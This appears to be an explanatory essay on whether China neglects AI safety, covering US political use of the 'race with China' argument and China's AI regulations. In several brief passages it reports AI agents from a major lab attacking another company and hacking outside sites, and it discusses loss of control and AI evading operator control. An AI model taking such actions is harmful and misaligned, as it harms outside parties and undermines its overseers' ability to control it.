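# Does China Ignore AI Safety? The Claim, Its Political Use and the Evidence

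## What people mean when they say China ignores AI safety

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both governments treat AI as part of a wider contest for power. The rivalry has led to a common argument in American politics that China neglects AI safety and will not hold back, so the United States must not regulate its own AI companies or slow them down.

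On September 15, 2026, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China", and that AI companies can regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had predicted on CNN that regulation would have the same effect, according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Both remarks are forecasts about who would win a race, and they could be right even if China is very careful about AI safety.

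Other versions start from the claim that China is careless. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Brian Tse (2025), who runs Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, summed up the reasoning as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Tse opposes the argument, and his wording is blunter than most of its supporters would choose. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports hearing a four-step version: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control; it can't slow down unless China does; China won't; therefore America can't. This version does not depend on China having weak rules or reckless companies.

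### Some terms

The dispute is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Severe risks are large-scale harms from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives two examples of abilities that developers would want to test for: discovering novel pathogens and intentionally evading a human operator's control.

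The fear of losing control became much more concrete in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, cited the attack in a September essay calling for slower development. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

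A pause halts the training of stronger models. A slowdown, also called pacing, lowers the rate at which capabilities advance. People often confuse the two. Amodei asked for a slowdown, and three days later Johnson ruled out a moratorium, which is a pause. Ordinary regulation doesn't have to involve either, since a law can require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities without restricting the pace of training.

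### Four claims in one

"China ignores AI safety, so we can't hold back" contains at least four claims:

- China's government ignores AI safety (the government claim).
- Chinese companies neglect it (the company claim).
- China would not join a slowdown (the slowdown claim).
- American regulation would hand China the lead (the lead claim).

These claims are logically independent. Suppose two countries compete to build aircraft, and one is ahead. The trailing country's government must inspect every new aircraft before it carries passengers, so the government claim is false. Its manufacturers run only the tests that inspectors ask for and skip tests for rare faults that could bring down a whole fleet, so the company claim is true. The trailing country also refuses any treaty limiting how fast either side introduces new designs, so the slowdown claim is true. The leading country could inspect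 its own aircraft at a cost of one percent and still sell better ones, so the lead claim is false.

If each inspection took two years, the lead claim might well become true, even though nothing about the rival had changed. If instead the rival's government abolished its inspectorate while its manufacturers, afraid of crashes, started running every test voluntarily, the government claim would become true and the company claim would become false.

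Real cases also show that China can address AI risks without agreeing to slow down. In September 2026, Beijing rejected Amodei's pacing plan while publishing a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide to AI risks, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Even on that reading, an authoritative Party outlet has published a warning about severe AI risks.

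Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed the Party's Politburo on AI, has expressed both attitudes. He co-authored a 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches human experts across most fields. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) recounts the paper's argument that an AGI might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that the default outcome would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. In December 2026 Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that regulation should aim at making AI trustworthy (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). These positions need not contradict each other, since by 2024 Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility, and someone who expects a danger to arrive late can take it seriously and still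 see no reason to slow down now.

The claim that safety rules would endanger America's lead could also be wrong even if China does ignore AI safety. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety testing in current American bills might add 0.1% to the cost of training a frontier model. People at AI laboratories suggested about 1%, counting staff, complexity and delay. That is an informal estimate from a few conversations, and it covers only testing rules; a pause would cost far more. But if it is anywhere near right, the United States could adopt such rules and keep most of its lead, whatever China did.

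The claims are logically independent, but evidence for one can still support another. A government that saw no danger in frontier AI would have little reason to join a slowdown, so proof of the government claim would support the slowdown claim. The reverse inference is much weaker, because a government can see the danger but fear falling behind even more. Sheehan's 2024 article quotes a long-standing Party phrase to that effect: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

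The claim that China would reject an AI slowdown also depends on the terms offered. Amodei's essay called for both pacing and tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) found that the hostile replies from China's Foreign Ministry and state media dealt overwhelmingly with what Amodei had written about China, and only lightly with pacing. Rejecting his plan is weaker evidence of opposition to a slowdown than rejecting one regardless of terms would be.

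### What "safety" can mean

All of this leaves open what China is supposed to be ignoring. In debates about AI, "safety" covers at least four different concerns.

"AI safety" can refer to several different concerns. One is content and social order, which means keeping a chatbot from producing material that the authorities consider harmful or destabilising. Another is consumer harm, the concern behind China's strict rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. A third is cybersecurity, which means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting everyone else from attackers who use AI. The fourth is severe risks. A country can be very strict about one of these and lax about another, and the same test result can count as safe in one sense and unsafe in another.

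A small test by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, illustrates the first meaning. The group asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two of them, from DeepSeek and Zhipu, named none and said the Chinese government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. A set of sample questions marketed alongside a Chinese safety standard treats Uyghur cultural preservation as a matter of "undermining national unity", so the evasive answers were safe by that measure. The test covered only three chatbots and a handful of questions, but that is enough to show that "safety" can be used in this sense.

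Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Chinese speakers use it for anything from political content to a model's cybersecurity to extreme risks. When the context does not make the meaning clear, Sheehan translates it as "safety/security".

The meaning of *anquan* can vary widely between official documents. China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the *anquan* of AI. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the document covered AI-generated content in another section. Sheehan therefore read the call as referring to large-scale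 threats to the public, but was unsure which threats the leadership meant.

Informed readers sometimes disagree even when they have the full text. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed an AI *anquan* pledge, which proposed a system for testing models during development. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus with Western developers on guarding against catastrophic risks. The China Media Project pointed out that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the government standard mentioned above, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", and concluded that the signatories probably understood *anquan* in that political sense. The pledge's wording doesn't show which interpretation is right, but knowing which tests the companies run would help.

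English speakers also disagree about what AI safety should cover, and some Western specialists regard talk of catastrophic risk as a distraction from present harms such as biased sentencing algorithms. But the gap between English and Chinese causes particular confusion. An American who says that China ignores safety may mean severe risks, while a Chinese official who replies that China takes *anquan* very seriously may mean social stability, so both statements could be true. The word "control" is similarly ambiguous. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has said that AI must stay under human control, and Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, asks whose control that would be. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes confidence in Beijing that the state could deal with a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet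 and rounding up those responsible. Officials who think this way might regulate AI heavily and still worry little about losing control of it.

### The actors

"China" in these arguments refers to several bodies with different jobs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and public AI services, and developers must register such services with it before release. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works to speed up AI adoption. It helps carry out the "AI+" initiative, which aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology is involved in research ethics, and its expert committee wrote as early as 2021 that AI should always be under human control.

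Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published an essay in September 2026 that sorted AI risks into six categories. The first was political security, which included hostile forces using synthetic video to sharpen social divisions. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research and has drawn up "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier risks. Lee judges that the people who work on such risks hold far less institutional power than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

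Four developers come up most often. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 of a commitment to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and in 2024 became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge made at a summit in Seoul. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Chan described in written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee how Moonshot's designs reduce the computing power needed for long texts.

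Chinese companies have promoted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fortune (2026) presents this as attractive to foreign customers, who can run a model on their own machines without worrying that somebody will shut it off. Open weights also mean that someone in Ohio can alter and use a Chinese model that no Chinese regulator or developer is able to supervise.

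In the United States, the Trump White House opposes new restrictions. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Democrats are taking control of Congress, which makes federal law, after the November 2026 elections. The states also legislate on their own, and Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, complains of thousands of "anti-AI" bills across the country.

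The main laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not all use China as a reason to be left alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call for pacing and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Amodei does accept a limited form of the lead claim. In his September essay, he warned that America can slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian states allows, and he asked for the chip controls for that reason.

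### Three positions

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States who point to China argue that it neglects safety and will not hold back, so the United States would lose its lead if it adopted rules or slowed down. Tse and others reply that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, so the United States cannot use Chinese neglect as an excuse for inaction. A third group, including the China Media Project, argues that China's rules protect the Party's political control and do little about the dangers of advanced AI.

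## How the argument has been used against American regulation and pauses

Most people who give China as a reason to leave American AI companies alone do so in a sentence or two. Put together from their own words, the argument in its strongest form has four premises:

1. Advanced AI decides which countries hold power. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, quotes the president: "Whoever wins AI, wins." Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.
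2. China is close behind. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed "that the race was very competitive".
3. China will not restrain itself. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on September 8, 2026.
4. American restraint therefore cuts the lead without making the world safer. With a moratorium, in Johnson's words, "we will lose our edge to China", and Chinese companies would go on to build whatever the Americans had declined to build.

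Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and stop training stronger models for a year. If the Chinese laboratories continue at the same speed, they end the year three months ahead. A rival then builds the dangerous system that the Americans had hoped to prevent.

The premises about power and about China's closeness don't depend on any of the four claims. The premise about Chinese restraint depends on the slowdown claim when the argument is used against a pause. When the argument is used against a law that requires safety tests, that premise depends on the government claim and the company claim, because the question is then whether Chinese developers already run such tests, either because they have to or by choice. The last premise includes the lead claim. It also depends on the company claim, because it assumes that Chinese models would be about as dangerous as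 the American ones they replaced.

### Privacy, antitrust and the first safety bills

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used those fears to argue against privacy and competition laws, years before anyone proposed a law on frontier AI.

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of the site's users. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Zuckerberg told senators that if they restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who worked under different rules. A news photographer captured his notes, which included an answer in case a senator proposed splitting up the company: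 "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, quotes the notes in its history of the race argument. Five years after the hearing, the institute described the United States as a global outlier because it still had no federal privacy law.

Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, made a similar point in 2019, saying that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security risks of several antitrust bills in Congress. The association argued, among other complaints, that limits on mergers would bind American companies but not foreign rivals. Former defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico reporters found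 that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

None of those bills became law, but the companies had other arguments and plenty of allies, so the outcome can't be attributed to the argument about China. The argument did not persuade the Biden White House, which said in its 2021 order on competition that the way to meet foreign monopolies was to promote competition, not to tolerate monopolies at home. Around the same time, as the AI Now Institute points out, Beijing was stepping up antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

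Marc Andreessen brought the argument into the debate over AI safety with a June 2023 essay opposing AI safety regulation. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in technology companies. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. His main complaint about China was that its government wanted to use AI to control its population, which is a different charge from neglecting safety tests. In October 2023, the Biden administration nevertheless ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

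The next large fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and left out smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. His stated reason had little to do with China, and the public record doesn't show that the opponents' China argument led to the veto.

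### The repeal of Biden's order and the fight over state laws

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks soon connected the two events, saying Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer, so R1 did not cause it. But R1 made the repeal much easier to justify publicly, because a Chinese company had just shown that it could build a model to rival America's best.

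The argument was next used against state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead. In July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Although the Republican majority wanted to beat China, it would not accept this way of doing it. Senators had many reasons, including child protection and states' rights.

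The White House continued the effort without Congress. Its AI Action Plan, published later that month, opened by saying that the United States was in a race to achieve global dominance in AI, and it discouraged state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States have continued to pass such laws. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

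In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour what it calls the pro-AI agenda, and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs, one of them for California. Transformer also lists gifts of $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and others. Such gifts buy goodwill on many subjects, from tariffs to mergers. Leading the Future is better evidence of how the industry uses the argument, because its stated purpose mentions China.

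In 2026 the administration became less consistent. In May Trump withdrew an executive order on AI. On June 2 he signed another, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described it as a sharp change of direction. The same month the White House used export control law to take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Chinese open-weight models stayed available during that time. The administration had warned about handicapping American companies, but in this case an immediate fear of cyberattacks outweighed the China argument.

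### September 2026

On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown, which prompted the most concentrated use of the argument so far. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, and some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the congressional recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). For a few days, new federal restrictions looked possible.

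Trump answered within a day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters on a trip to Ireland, adding that he wanted to keep it that way. He granted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He also called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026).

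The charge of conspiracy goes further than the older argument that people who want regulation are mistaken about its effects. The newer claim is that they are helping the enemy. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, had made this claim earlier in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI with two Chinese scientists. Kelly claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers such as Sanders who called for more regulation were "walking right into it".

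In June, before Amodei's essay appeared, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, which is the clearest official statement of the slowdown claim. The Center for American Progress pointed out that this reason for rejecting a pause would disappear if China agreed to cooperate, though it conceded that Bessent might still reject one.

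Johnson's position was softer than his best-known line suggests. Murphy presented his remarks on CNN as a warning about regulation in general. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) gives a longer quotation, which is narrower: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Two days later, he told reporters that companies could regulate themselves, but also that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers, Reuters reported. He expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" on AI, but rejected an international agency to regulate it. Johnson used China to rule out a moratorium, but left room for the kind of rules that SB 1047's supporters had wanted, provided that companies adopted them voluntarily.

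The industry got roughly that. On September 29, company leaders met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments to internal controls and to internal and external review. In the speech transcribed in *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (Turton, 2026), Johnson listed "maintaining our edge over China" among the aims to be balanced, along with benefits for Americans and product safety. The moratorium had made no progress, and Garekar found no firm plans in Congress for a law of any kind.

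The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected these calls in early October, despite progress at his summit with Xi. By November, Bessent was describing an official dialogue with Beijing that would cover how to test advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) shows that the dialogue included no commitment to slow down. An official who believed China had no interest in safety would have little reason to set up such a dialogue, so Bessent's objection seems to apply only to pausing.

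### Who says that China neglects safety

Few of these speakers said that China ignores AI safety. Trump, Johnson, Andreessen, the campaign against SB 1047 and Leading the Future all warned that China might win, and Bessent warned that it would not pause.

People who compared the two countries' rules came closest to accusing China of neglect. Zuckerberg said Chinese competitors worked under different regimes, and Sandberg said nobody in China would break up its tech giants. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a federal privacy bill, arguing that America was in a global race with China, and others in that debate described Chinese companies as having free access to personal data. The AI Now Institute replied that China had a growing body of data protection law, but added that passing a law doesn't guarantee its enforcement. David Sacks's complaint about Biden's order also depends on whether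 China regulates its own AI companies.

A different complaint concerns the values behind Chinese AI. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that American AI built on democratic principles had to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) This complaint could still apply if China tested every model thoroughly for severe risks, and such testing might even make the models more useful to an authoritarian government.

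Proof that China regulates AI heavily would weaken Sacks's case for repealing Biden's order and much of what companies told Congress about privacy, but it would barely affect the argument Trump, Bessent and Johnson made in September 2026. Their argument fails only if China would join a slowdown, or if restraint would harm America less than they think.

Some people who fear Chinese competition still support regulation. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member and chair of the group Humans First, told Fox News after Johnson's CNN interview that America needs guardrails for children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

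### The same premise for other ends

Defence companies have cited the AI race with China when seeking government contracts. Wang, Scale AI's chief executive at the time, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that whichever country was fastest to adopt new technology in warfare would win. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

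OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked the race with it in every proposal, including those for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data.

Anthropic draws a different conclusion from the same fear. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on selling it advanced chips. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente", a group of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need. The group would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for moving towards democracy. In his September 2026 essay, which tied any slowdown to the size of America's lead, he also asked for outside scrutiny of American developers. If chip controls left Chinese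 laboratories 18 months behind instead of six, American companies would gain a year in which they could test models more slowly and still stay ahead.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, also appeals to the race but argues for the opposite policy. It has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks agreed, arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Anthropic and Nvidia therefore both accept that there is a race but disagree about its most important policy. Each favours a policy that suits its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

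Developers have also applied this reasoning to their own safety commitments, citing any competitor, not just China. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to hold back training whenever its safety measures fell short. In February 2026 it replaced that with a weaker promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its nearest competitors are American, so a treaty with Beijing alone would not be enough to restore the original promise.

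In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they can stop on their own for a short time. After their models had hacked outside sites, both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic said that it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". David Sacks was unimpressed by the demand for coordination. He wrote to Amodei that if a company finds its own models frightening, it should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

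### What research on the rhetoric can show about motive

Transformer, an AI policy publication, based its article on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's writer. They trace how technology companies have used the race to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, said it is "an open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

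The AI Now Institute covers earlier years and argues that a sporadic talking point has become an institutional position. Its timeline includes Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Congress had created the commission, which called in 2021 for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. When it closed that October, Schmidt and the commission's director founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with the same stated goals.

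Such records can establish who said what, when, and who stood to gain, but not what a speaker believed. Someone who invests in AI because they think it will decide the balance of power will say the same things, and profit in the same way, as someone who made up the threat to sell software. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The order of events is equally consistent with his making the argument for profit and with his investing because he believed it.

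Both histories also collect cases where people mentioned China. To measure how much the argument matters, one would also want to count the regulatory fights where companies didn't mention China, and compare the outcomes with those where they did.

The best evidence of insincerity is a claim by Altman that was later checked. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, he told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", though this is only one official's judgement of one claim. Zuckerberg's case is more ambiguous. Two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to win over the Chinese government, but being shut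 out of the Chinese market may well have led him to see Chinese companies as a threat.

But many people with no commercial interest in the argument have held the same belief. Axios reporters found in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to the subject of China. Those officials restricted chip sales at a real cost to American companies. The Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns" and that many influential people in Washington now treat the race as fact.

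The critics are also involved in the dispute. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded research centres that helped to shape Biden's chip controls and has close links with Anthropic. The article discloses this and includes that network in its criticism, which makes it more credible. The motives on either side settle little about China, since DeepSeek released R1 in 2025 even if Altman made up a secret Chinese project in 2017.

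### Whether the public accepts the argument

Polls suggest that most American voters would rather develop AI carefully than race to build it first. In the summer of 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful, controlled approach that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach. The wording favoured that answer, since it presented only the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists. When asked another question, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building extremely powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build it as fast as possible to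 outpace China.

A 2025 Gallup survey is harder to dismiss, because Gallup's partner was Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists to help America win the competition. The survey found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest development with fewer rules. But the question didn't mention China, and people who accept a slower pace in the abstract might change their minds if they thought it would let China overtake America.

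## The counterclaim that China regulates AI more heavily

David Sacks complained that nobody had asked whether China would burden its own companies the way Biden's AI order burdened American ones. By then, Chinese companies had worked under binding national AI rules for almost three years. They had to test a chatbot and register it with the government before offering it to the public.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI have both made this argument to American readers. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the past four years. Most of his evidence concerns requirements on companies, which must vet their training data and test their models at length before release.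 Both versions of Trump's 2026 executive order placed far lighter demands on American developers. The rules began with censorship, but in the past two years the government has moved on to labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses.

Tse adds evidence that Chinese leaders take AI safety seriously. Xi warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025. The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. In the first half of 2025, China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined. Ding Xuexiang, whom Tse describes as China's top technology official, told the Davos forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

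Binding rules are the strongest evidence that China regulates AI more heavily. Speeches and plans are weaker evidence because they are easy to produce, and the number of standards is a poor guide to how strict they are.

### The rules in order

| In force | Subject | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Register the algorithm, assess its security, let users switch it off |
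| January 2023 | Deepfakes and other synthetic media | Label misleading content, check users' real names, limit misuse |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services | Screen training data, test the model, register before release |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Attach visible labels and hidden ones |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | General provisions on AI ethics and risk assessment |
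| July 2026 | Human-like companion services | Warn users about dependence, offer no virtual partners to minors |

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to 2017, when the Communist Party attacked the news apps of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because an algorithm rather than an editor decided what people read. Platforms now have to "actively transmit positive energy" and adjust their lists of hot topics by hand to match government priorities.

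The drafters also added protections for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, because journalists and academics had documented how delivery apps drove couriers into dangerous working conditions. They barred excessive price discrimination and gave users a right to an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

The same regulation created the algorithm registry, an online database that later rules have reused. Developers whose algorithms could sway public opinion must disclose their training methods and datasets, and must assess the algorithms' *anquan* themselves. The public sees a shortened version of each filing.

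Regulators finished the deepfake rules on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules technically covered most generative AI, but the CAC wrote a separate regulation for chatbots. Its April 2023 draft would have required both the training data and the output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could do at the time. The version that took effect on August 15 requires companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

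The labelling rules of September 2025 require a visible or audible notice that content is AI-generated, plus a hidden label that makes it traceable, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute for the first time, but it is the weakest evidence in the table of a burden on companies. It provides for state support for AI research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment, without setting a standard that developers must meet.

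In April 2026 ten government departments added a trial guideline on ethics. Organisations working on AI must set up internal ethics committees, and experts organised by the government must review high-risk projects, including systems that can influence public opinion or make autonomous decisions where safety is critical.

The newest regulation covers companion chatbots. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five agencies issued it on April 10, 2026, citing emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Under the rules described in HKCNA's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), providers may not set out to replace users' social lives, control them psychologically or make them addicted. They must also use a pop-up or similar notice to remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that the regulation bans offering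 virtual companions or romantic partners to minors.

Scott Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), considered the draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance, well beyond its early focus on controlling internet content. The draft is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that Chinese regulators care only about censorship.

### The missing AI law

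China still has no general AI law. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards one. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) collected reactions to a draft written by Chinese legal experts, and Sheehan also expected a "capstone" law in the years ahead. The legal guide publisher Chambers describes more recent legislative work as a turn away from a standalone comprehensive law.

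The official plans for 2026 support this. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the yearly programme of China's legislature, schedules 34 bills for review, none of them about AI. It lists the "healthy development" of AI only among the preparatory projects, which officials should research and draft now and legislators may take up as circumstances allow. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, the State Council promised in May, in the preface to its own plan, to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it intends to submit is about AI.

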